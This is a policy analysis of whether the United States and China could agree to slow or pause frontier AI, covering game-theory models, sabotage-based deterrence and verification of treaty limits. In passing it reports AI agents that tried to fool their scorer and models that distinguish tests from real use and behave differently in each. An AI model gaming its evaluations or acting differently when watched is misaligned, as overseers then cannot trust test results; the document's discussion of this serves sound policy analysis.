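Sinha thinks Amodei's plan belongs in this world, since it asks American companies to slow down while chip controls hold China back. He objects that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support him, because a wider gap makes the laggard more inclined to race. But chip controls could still make its race less dangerous, so Amodei could accept Sinha's point and still want them. In the case above, a laggard that races against a paused leader wins 38% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is 6%. If the leader's chance on equal terms were 99% instead of 88%, the laggard would win about 4% of the time and the risk would be below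 1%.

The model also partly supports both sides of a disagreement about close races. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because both countries can then reach powerful AI at about the same time. Roussel and colleagues think the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two are nearly level. In the model, a close race makes a truce acceptable to both sides at a lower cost, and also makes it depend more on trust. A joint pause between equals can hold once the cost passes 1.6, compared with 3.6 for the unequal pair. But equals who distrust each other may keep racing until the cost reaches 8.9, while the leader of the unequal pair would stop at 1.4.

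### What the Leuven model leaves out

The fourth parameter is described as "uncertainty", but it measures how much luck decides which country wins, because in the formulas one always does. More luck makes a pause more attractive because speed then matters less. Doubt that superintelligence is possible would work differently, since it lowers the chance of the prize and the chance of catastrophe together. In the worked example, a 50% chance that nobody can build it would halve both the gain from racing alone and the risk, so the threshold would stay at 100. Such doubt might still discourage a race by making the investment look wasteful, but the model doesn't include that cost.

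In the model, a country can still win after both have paused, so the model describes a temporary halt for safety work before somebody builds superintelligence, not the open-ended prohibition that the Future of Life Institute wants. The difference matters most to the country that is behind, because it would probably still lose after a temporary halt, while neither country wins under a lasting ban. China might therefore accept a ban at a lower estimate of the danger than the table suggests, and the United States might accept one only at a higher estimate.

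*The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, presents its model as a reply to people who think a pause must always be against a state's interests. It does not predict a pause. It contrasts superintelligence with the atomic bomb, whose makers understood well how it worked and expected it to harm the target. An AI that escaped control would threaten its developer as much as the rival, so building it first would offer no protection.

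The claim that governments are moving towards the conditions for a pause is weaker. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, and they cite opinion polls and official action since 2023. One of their main examples is Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked. They published in May, before the Hugging Face attack, which is probably better evidence for their view than anything they had at the time. Two months later, Bessent named rogue agents as a subject for talks with China.

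Sinha's deeper objection is that a large enough estimate of harm can justify any pause, and the people who want the pause supply the estimate. That is true, but the people who want to race also supply the estimate of the winner's advantage. Neither estimate is based on measurement, so the model is more useful for identifying what two people disagree about than for determining who is right.

### Deterrence by sabotage

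In these models, each country must accept whatever the other does. In practice, a state that feared losing might attack its rival's AI programme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a strategy, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), on that possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.

The argument starts with a state that watches a rival approach superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. Either way the state's survival is at risk, so it has a reason to act before the rival finishes. It could begin with covert operations to spoil training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If each side knows that the other can and will do this, neither has much reason to seek dominance.

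The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

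To make the arrangement less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance what would provoke them and how they would escalate. They also want states to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to add inspections gradually. Their clearest red line is a huge fleet of AIs developing the next generation of AI without people. They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists human staff.

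### Would the threat work?

One objection is that sabotage may be too weak a punishment. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. The worked example supports this. Suppose a lone racer has a 50% chance of suffering an attack that only restores equality. Its expected gain falls from 10 to 5, but its risk of causing a catastrophe also halves, so racing is still worthwhile until C reaches 100. If the attack also caused the racer a loss of 10, through destroyed equipment or a wider conflict, racing would have no expected gain even if AI were perfectly safe.

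Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a determined racer. The racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which leaves less for research, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. This could plausibly slow a race, but that would achieve much less than preventing one.

The threat also has to be believable. Policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that an attacker would have to fear retaliation. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear response. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

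Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an attacker needn't hit hundreds of targets, because frontier development depends on a few enormous data centres, a fragile supply chain for chips and laboratories with poor security. The victim may not even be able to prove who was responsible. The argument is reasonable for now, though it will weaken as companies spread their training across more sites and protect them better. It is also much more convincing as a case that attacks could delay development by some months than that they could stop it permanently.

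### Seeing the danger in time

A state that misreads a rival's AI work may fail to stop a real bid for dominance, or attack a rival that isn't making one. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American spies who see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a superintelligence project. Spies could also watch chips and data centres closely but miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed comparatively little hardware.

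Arnold worries more that each side would attack early because it expected the other to. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these fears, whether or not anyone adopts their strategy, and that openness and agreed red lines would reduce them. They also expect self-improving AI to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

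Red lines are harder to draw than this suggests. Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that deterrence can survive some vagueness, because no state has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. But a blackout is easier to see than a change in how an AI company works. Anthropic's AI already writes most of its code, and outsiders would struggle to tell when its engineers had stopped making the important decisions. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge that from stolen documents and electricity use, and might have to advise on an act of war on that basis.

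Mazarr instead wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind and protect their societies against AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. A government can begin such measures without anyone's consent. In the worked example, they would reduce the penalty for losing but not the prize for winning, so a country that wanted to dominate would still race. They also offer only limited protection against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

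### Who is the player?

All these models treat a country as having a single set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government also has to win elections every few years, which can conflict with the country's long-term interests. A president who expects the worst dangers to arrive after he has left office may give them half the weight they deserve, which in the worked example has the same effect as halving C. Companies have a similar bias, because their shareholders would receive much of the profit from winning but bear only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe.

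Divisions within a government also make its policy harder for a rival to predict. Chinese negotiators deal with a Treasury and a Commerce Department that have fought in public over chips, and with a president who opposed adding guardrails in September and supported joint ones in November. Even if China wanted to copy American restraint, it would have to guess how long that restraint would last.

The two countries may also have different goals. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States concentrates on frontier models and China on using AI throughout its economy. If so, China has less to gain from winning the race and would accept limits even if it thought the danger was somewhat lower. Americans who assume that Beijing sees the race as they do may be overestimating how hard it would be to persuade China to accept limits.

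### When leaders disagree about the risk

In the RAND model, both governments have the same view of the danger. It isn't clear that Trump and Xi do, and a single sceptic can be enough to prevent an agreement. Suppose C is 150 in the worked example, and one leader accepts the 10% and 15% risks while the other thinks they are a tenth as large. The sceptic will race whatever the other leader does, because by his estimates racing is the better choice until C reaches 1,000. The worried leader would have kept an agreement, but he can see that the sceptic will race, and with C at 150 he does better by racing too.

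Persuading the sceptical leader would therefore do more than reassuring the one who is already worried. Exchanging incident reports and test results could bring the two governments' estimates closer together, which is a larger purpose than avoiding misunderstandings. Sinha complains that Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips but only one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

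Shared evidence could also help when only one side appears to see a danger. Each government may suspect the other of exaggerating to slow its rival down, but results that scientists from both countries produced together would be harder to dismiss.

### Is there a race, and can anyone win it?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question how much a country would gain by winning the race. They start with a standard prisoner's dilemma. A country that races alone gets 4 and the one that holds back gets 0, while each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because racing is dangerous. For instance, faster development leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next arrives. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as when both hold back, because being first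 may not bring dominance.

Their reason is that dominance may require a very large lead. A country with today's best model might be able to defend itself against an AI one generation ahead, but be helpless against one 15 generations ahead. A country that is behind could also steal the leading model or sabotage the leader's project. Rapid self-improvement might produce a large enough lead, but with a greater risk of losing control of the AI.

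Even with these changes, racing is never worse for a country than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. In the revised table, a country gets 3 if its rival holds back, whether or not it races itself. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that a country can influence its rival, through deterrence or through cooperation that brings benefits of its own. They warn that a government that races because it thinks a race is inevitable may cause one.

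They wrote in July 2025 that there was no AGI race, citing low government investment and the free movement of researchers between laboratories and countries. American officials now speak as if there is one, though that is weaker evidence about China. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. If this is right, a country could be well ahead in one field and behind in another, and no single moment would decide the contest.

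A lead is also hard to define. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks whether it means better benchmark scores, stronger cyber defences or more robots in factories, since a different country may lead in each. He would count only a gap that changes what one side can do to the other. The available estimates of the American lead mostly compare models or chips, so they cannot be used as the capability gap in the Leuven model.

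Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about the size of the gap between rivals makes a pause more stable, because a leader that is unsure of its lead can't be confident of winning. But countries in their model can't attack each other. If sabotage is possible, the same uncertainty can push a frightened government to strike first, as Arnold fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would probably create uncertainty about the balance of power and encourage states to automate nuclear decisions. For a country considering a pause, knowing whether its rival has stopped too matters more than knowing how far ahead the rival is.

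## What limits could be agreed, and could they be checked?

Whether a government can check that its rival is complying depends on what they agreed to limit. In his September essay Amodei divided cooperation with China into four levels: a ban on AI-made biological weapons, compulsory safety tests, a speed limit on AI self-improvement and a full pause. The first two mainly concern models that companies release, which foreigners can examine. A speed limit or a pause would apply to work inside laboratories, where foreigners can see very little.

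### What earlier treaties limited

In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Other countries could detect an explosion in the open air from far away, but a small underground one looked much like an earthquake on the instruments of the time. Washington wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to settle doubtful cases, and Moscow offered two or three. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha takes this as a warning to anyone who wants to limit AI, because the treaty covered only tests that a rival could see.

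The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) followed the same principle. The 1972 interim agreement capped missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite, and both promised not to hide them or interfere with the other's satellites. Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit them. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals kept growing under the cap.

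Outsiders can monitor AI hardware, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips and satellites can photograph the land, power lines and cooling equipment that a large data centre needs. They can't see algorithms or what work a data centre is doing. A cap on compute could therefore push developers towards better algorithms, much as the cap on missile launchers encouraged extra warheads.

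Negotiators later found partial ways around this problem. Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, which the Senate never approved, every missile of a type that had been tested with several warheads counted as carrying them. Bombers armed with long-range cruise missiles had to look different from those without. An AI agreement could similarly count every large cluster of chips as a training cluster unless its owner proved otherwise. Companies could also build some data centres with slow connections between the chips, which would be good enough for running many models but poor for training big ones. Training and running models are harder to tell apart than they used to be, because a model now does much of its training by attempting tasks repeatedly, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

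### A ban on AI-made biological weapons

Amodei would start by banning AI assistance for biological weapons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which both the United States and China have joined, already bans the weapons. A new agreement would add a duty to prevent AI models from helping people make them.

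The leading American companies have already asked for laws on this. In June 2026 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis jointly warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many biotechnology questions, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. Answering questions is easier than growing a virus, so such results may overstate what an amateur could do with a model's help.

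Either government could check for breaches by questioning the other's public models, and a model that gave useful instructions would be evidence of one. Chinese open-weight models would be especially easy to test because anyone can download them. But anyone can also retrain them to remove their safeguards, so testers would have to try that too.

These tests would miss a secret model in a military laboratory. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. An AI ban would probably not expose such a programme either. But the ban would mainly target terrorists and other criminals, whom both governments want to stop, so neither would gain much by letting its companies cheat. This level is therefore the easiest of the four to agree on, even with weak verification.

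### Tests before release

The next step would be to require developers to test powerful models for hacking ability, biological dangers and alignment before releasing them. The exchange that Bessent described in November would involve sharing testing methods, but nobody would have to use them. If testing were compulsory, the two governments would also have to agree on a pass mark and on what happens to a model that fails.

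Releases are public, so the other government would notice if a company launched a model without publishing any test results. False results would be harder to spot. The other government could repeat the tests on the released model, and a large discrepancy would suggest fraud or incompetence. That government would need to test the same version, because developers often update models after launch.

An honest company could still certify a dangerous model, because a model that can fool its scorer, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July, may behave well in a test and badly afterwards. Examiners might keep their questions secret to make cheating harder, but then a rival could not judge whether the test was fair.

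Amodei also wants a global standards body, though he admits that giving it "real teeth" would not be easy, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Without such a body, each government would certify its own companies' models, and its rival would have to trust the certificate until the model was released. A company could also avoid the tests by keeping a model for internal use.

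### A speed limit on self-improvement

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would deal with those internal models directly. Amodei cites SALT as a precedent for the United States and China setting such a limit together. Sinha objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. He says the plan needs "a speedometer nobody has built". Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable".

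The closest equivalent to counting missiles would be limiting the growth of training compute, for instance by letting each country's largest training run double once a year. Inspectors could estimate the largest possible run from the number of chips. But better algorithms could let developers make faster progress with the same compute, so the limit would constrain them less each year even if every country complied.

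The two governments could instead limit how fast models' abilities grow, but the available measurements of that speed differ widely. Anthropic said in June that the length of tasks its models could reliably complete alone was doubling about every four months, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. That rate amounts to about eightfold growth in a year. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, puts the doubling time at seven months for software development and five months for cybersecurity, which amounts to about threefold and fivefold growth in a year. These rates measure different abilities, and the choice of test would decide whether a given limit was strict or generous. A laboratory could also hide how fast it was progressing by delaying tests of its best model.

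Amodei's proposed American law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor, a limit that doesn't require measuring the model's ability. A company's internal records of which models its researchers and agents used would show whether it had complied, but satellite images would not. Each country would therefore need inspectors inside the other's laboratories, or evaluators that both trusted. The United States could build on the evaluators already embedded at two companies, but China would probably not accept the findings of an American nonprofit invited in by an American company. The delay may also slow research less than its length suggests, since a company could keep using its previous model in the meantime.

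Fist and colleagues, mostly at the Institute for Progress, propose setting thresholds in advance for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. This would not require measuring speed continuously, but someone would still have to detect that a company had crossed a threshold. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. They want the US government to speed up the development of verification technology for parties that distrust each other, which suggests that they do not think it is ready.

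### A full pause

Amodei thinks a global pause is unlikely because governments would find it extremely difficult to verify. In one respect, though, a pause is easier to check than a speed limit, because any large training run would breach the pause. Under a speed limit, inspectors who discovered such a run would still have to work out whether the developer was going too fast.

Inspectors would have to tell training apart from the use of existing models, unless the agreement closed every large data centre. A satellite could easily confirm that a data centre was shut, because it would be cold and dark. But closing them all would take AI away from everyone who relies on it, and a government would need to be very frightened to agree to that.

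Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei gives up on a pause too quickly. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that very low risk would require many years of slower development, and that a domestic slowdown could not provide enough time because the American lead over China is much shorter. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that Washington was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei would instead widen the American lead over three to five years, then negotiate.

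### The MIRI draft agreement

One of the deals Lifland recommends comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Nate Soares works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty text with commentary. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people continued to use existing models.

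The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states later. A technical body would authorise AI projects and update the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join, and would deny AI chips to those that stayed out.

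The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft relies on limits that apply long before an AI reaches that point. If anyone exceeds these limits without authorisation, the other parties are to assume the aim is to build superintelligence.

#### The training thresholds

The main limits are on the total compute used in a training run. The table also shows how long it would take to reach each limit with 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster an owner could keep outside the monitoring system.

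| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time for 16 H100s to reach the limit at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | About 7 days |
| New model, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods | About 2 years |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Already past the limit |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | About 73 days |

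The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 per second. At that rate, 10^24 operations would take 63 million seconds, or two years. Training rarely keeps chips fully busy, and at half speed it would take four years. Calculating with less precise numbers could roughly double the speed and halve those times.

A cluster just large enough to require registration would be only slightly faster. So the draft leaves small owners alone without giving them a practical way to train a large new model in secret. Secret work on existing models would be easier. Sixteen chips could reach the lower limit for further training in about five months at half speed, although they might not have enough memory for the largest models.

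The ceiling for new models is strict by today's standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both are already available to download, but the ceiling would prohibit training another model on that scale. It is a hundredth of the level at which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report to the government. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they describe their figures as guesses that need more study.

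#### Chips and research

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. In 2025 that many H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect companies, universities and governments but hardly any individuals. Chips in different buildings would count as one cluster if they had fast enough connections or worked together on the same task. The definition makes no exception for armed forces.

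Governments would have to find existing chips as well as track new ones from the factory. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to combine sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. They would also let inspectors demand access to suspicious sites. Inspectors would then need continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first, to check whether the owner was training a new model or running an existing one.

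The agreement would also ban research that makes frontier AI more capable or helps people evade monitoring. Medium-sized training runs could use only techniques on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar technique in such a run, that would be evidence of banned research. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could track them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protections. This is the most intrusive part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues call research bans "controversial and normally a bad idea".

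#### Violations and the end of the agreement

Members would take suspected violations to a dispute process meant to prevent unnecessary use of force. They could respond first with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then with other measures to disrupt a project. They would also promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable action against dangerous projects in countries outside the agreement. These measures come close to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed as a deterrent, except that governments would agree on the rules first.

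These penalties could work against a small country, but they would be much weaker against the United States or China. If China broke the agreement, it could block a response in a council whose only members were the two countries. The United States could still impose its own sanctions, resume development or attack. Each country's main reason to keep its promise would be that the other could resume development too.

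Scher and colleagues propose no fixed end date for the restrictions. They suggest lifting them once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and agree on methods that work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global supervision. They say a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough.

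Some people think the pause could be short because AI could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be able to solve the hardest problems, while systems that could solve them may already be dangerous. They might also be misaligned, in which case people couldn't trust their research on how to align later systems. Amodei is more optimistic about what an extra year or two of research could achieve.

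Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up some of AI's benefits and the American technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, and propose starting with openness and confidence-building measures. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods would fit that early stage.

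### What inspectors could see, and which secrets they would learn

A government can already watch a rival's large data centres by satellite, but most other methods of checking need the rival's consent. The table compares the methods as of late 2026.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power monitoring | Where large data centres are and roughly how busy they are | In use | Few, since no one needs permission to look |
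| Chip tracking | Who receives new chips, and where | Practical for new chips; much harder for those already sold | Customers, stockpiles and military purchases |
| Inspectors in data centres | Which chips are present and, with enough access, what they are doing | Possible with present technology, but intrusive | Hardware design, models and military projects |
| Monitoring built into chips | Whether a chip is training a model or running one | Early development | Little, if the chip reports only that answer |
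| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether people are doing forbidden research | Familiar from other fields | Unpublished methods and the names of key staff |
| Embedded evaluators | How a company trains and uses its models | In use at Anthropic and OpenAI, with incomplete access | Potentially almost everything |

Satellites are good at detecting only large computing sites. Sixteen H100 chips and the servers that hold them draw about 20 kilowatts, too little for any satellite to detect. A hundred thousand would draw well over 100 megawatts and need heavy cooling, so they would be much harder to hide.

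Chip tracking could begin at the factory. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what left it. The chip industry is concentrated enough for similar inspections. Chips already sold would be harder to track. Blackwell chips have reportedly reached Chinese developers despite the export controls, and if the US government cannot track its own country's exports, it would struggle to assure Beijing that it had found every chip in the United States.

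Monitoring built into chips looks like the best way to protect secrets, because a chip could in principle report that it was running an approved model without revealing the model or the user's questions. But Scher and colleagues say that these methods are at an early stage and that an owner could probably defeat them if inspectors did not know where the chips were. For example, an owner might refuse to install an update.

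Each side would also have to trust the monitoring devices. Chinese officials already worried about tampering with H200 chips, and they would be even more suspicious of an American monitor that stayed inside a Chinese data centre. The two countries could build the monitors together or inspect each other's designs, but either arrangement would take time. Until then, inspectors would need the kind of physical access that reveals the most about a data centre.

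Companies have similar worries. Anthropic and OpenAI already withhold some information from their embedded evaluators, and they would surely withhold more from a team that included Chinese officials. An inspector who could see exactly how a company trained its model might learn enough to copy it, so verification could spread the knowledge that the MIRI draft is meant to contain. Inspectors could reduce this risk by checking only the number of chips and the type of work, but then they would be less likely to notice a new algorithm.

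### Could better algorithms defeat the limits?

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling to about a third each year, according to 2024 research cited by Scher and colleagues. If that continued, a fixed compute ceiling would permit more capable models every year. Training that takes 16 H100s four years at half speed today would take 16 months on the same chips after one year of progress. It would take about five months after two years of progress, and 54 days after three.

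Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips, and inspectors might get no warning.

Scher and colleagues give this as their reason for banning research. Governments could keep lowering the ceiling instead, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. Their reasoning is sound, but it makes the whole agreement depend on the research ban, its least visible part. Chips are expensive and come from a handful of suppliers, while a good research idea can be written down in a notebook. Researchers usually need experiments to find out whether an idea works, so the limits on chips would still slow them down somewhat.

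The plan to keep track of researchers was also easier to defend in 2025. If AI agents can do a growing share of the work, as Anthropic says they can, an inspector could interview every scientist in a laboratory and still miss research by thousands of agents. The 2025 draft says governments must halt development before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI development, because after that they would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. By Amodei's account, the industry is now close to that point or past it. An agreement signed in 2027 would probably need limits on using frontier models for research, which the draft was meant to avoid because they would be more invasive.

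### Could a country hide a site?

A site with thousands of chips is easier to hide than one with a hundred thousand. At the 2025 price, a government could buy 1,600 H100s for about $50 million, and they would need roughly 2 megawatts of power, about as much as a medium-sized factory. Running at half their maximum speed, they could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about two months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them four years, which makes a hidden site of that size a poor way to overtake today's frontier. But after three years of unrestricted progress in algorithms, the same site could train a model as capable as the one from that four-year run in less than two months.

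For this reason Scher and colleagues insist on finding old chips, a task that grows with every year of delay. Voluntary declarations wouldn't be enough, they argue, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. They thought in 2025 that large secret government facilities probably did not exist yet, but warned that this could change as states came to see AI as strategically valuable.

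An even stricter agreement would destroy the chips and close the factories that make them. A country that broke it might need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas one with working data centres could resume training almost at once. Scher and colleagues rejected the stricter option because they thought it balanced safety and political feasibility poorly. They rely instead on strong inspections and the will to enforce them.

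Scher and colleagues also set a higher standard than past treaties have met. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. A nuclear treaty could count as a success despite four failures in half a century. Scher and colleagues think a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, so they cannot accept even one failure. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller might settle for an agreement that makes cheating slow and expensive, since that would still gain time.

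### Would the agreement concentrate power?

An agency that knows the location of every large cluster, approves training runs and tracks researchers would have powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this, but they think the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that it could control, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in history. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts some nuclear research. They would limit the agency's powers through narrow legal authority, openness and control by several countries.

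The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and somebody could control it. If it is decades away or impossible, the agreement would create new powers to prevent a concentration of power that is not imminent and may never happen. The safeguards would also protect researchers much less in China than in the United States. An American researcher could challenge an interrogation in court or complain to a newspaper, while the Chinese government could cite the treaty to justify one.

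The United States and China would control the arrangement at first, even though it is meant to be shared by several countries, because they would be the Executive Council's only initial members. Sinha points out that every measure to slow China also slows everyone else, including a third-place country such as India. The US and Chinese governments would also have a large say in when the pause ended and who ran the supervised project that followed. If that project succeeded, the people running it would hold the same power that the agreement had kept out of private hands.

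## What can other governments and international bodies do?

The MIRI draft would need nearly every country to join, but most governments have little frontier development to limit. A UN scientific panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). Other governments can't slow frontier AI much by restraining their own companies, so they have to influence Washington and Beijing, or at least prepare rules that the two might later accept.

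### The American position in international forums

The United States once helped to lead this work. In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both endorsed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Countries at the summit also commissioned a scientific report on the dangers, according to the House of Lords Library. More than 100 experts worked on its second edition, the International AI Safety Report (2026), which warns that some models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each.

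The Trump administration changed course at the Paris summit in February 2025. Vice President Vance told delegates that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and the United States refused to sign the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China signed it. Britain also refused, but said the text was too vague about global governance and national security. The statement contained no binding limits, so the American refusal was mostly symbolic.

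In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". That same week, Trump offered the General Assembly a verification system that would use AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. He evidently had no objection to international verification in general, but his proposal did not include inspection of the AI itself.

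The United States also turned against the UN's new scientific panel on AI. In August 2025 it let the General Assembly create the panel without a vote. When the Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, the United States demanded a vote and argued that the panel overreached the UN's mandate, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. The appointments were approved by 117 votes to 2, and the UN's record shows that only Paraguay voted with the United States. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* adds that China, Russia and America's European and Asian allies all voted in favour.

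The next summit in the Bletchley series opened in New Delhi a few days later. Kratsios repeated there that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. But the Americans joined China and more than 80 other countries in endorsing the closing declaration, whose initiatives were all voluntary. The administration seems willing to sign an international text on AI if it creates no authority over American companies.

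Trump himself took the same position at the UN in September 2026, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He added that "we have to be careful", as Kovac (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. On 19 November he told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen that the United States opposed every form of "globalist" regulation and anything else that might control or restrain SI. According to Interfax-Ukraine, which quotes the speech at length, he also called the technology almost entirely good but with "some bad elements" that need careful management.

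A day later Trump promised joint guardrails with Xi. The two positions are compatible if his main objection is to other governments and UN officials having a say. He seems willing to consider at least a mild rule that he negotiates with Xi himself. A British prime minister or a UN official would find it harder to persuade him, since he may dislike a sensible proposal simply because it came from them.

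### What the UN bodies can do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can investigate and publish but can't make rules. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN has no power to change their findings. They produce an annual report and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. The General Assembly told them to be "non-prescriptive" and to leave out military uses of AI, so they can't recommend a treaty or examine weapons programmes.

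The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July. The *Preliminary Report* warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. It adds that by the time governments have clear proof of a danger, it may be too late to act on it. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* notes another of the panel's findings, that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Those countries have to take the word of an AI company or another government.

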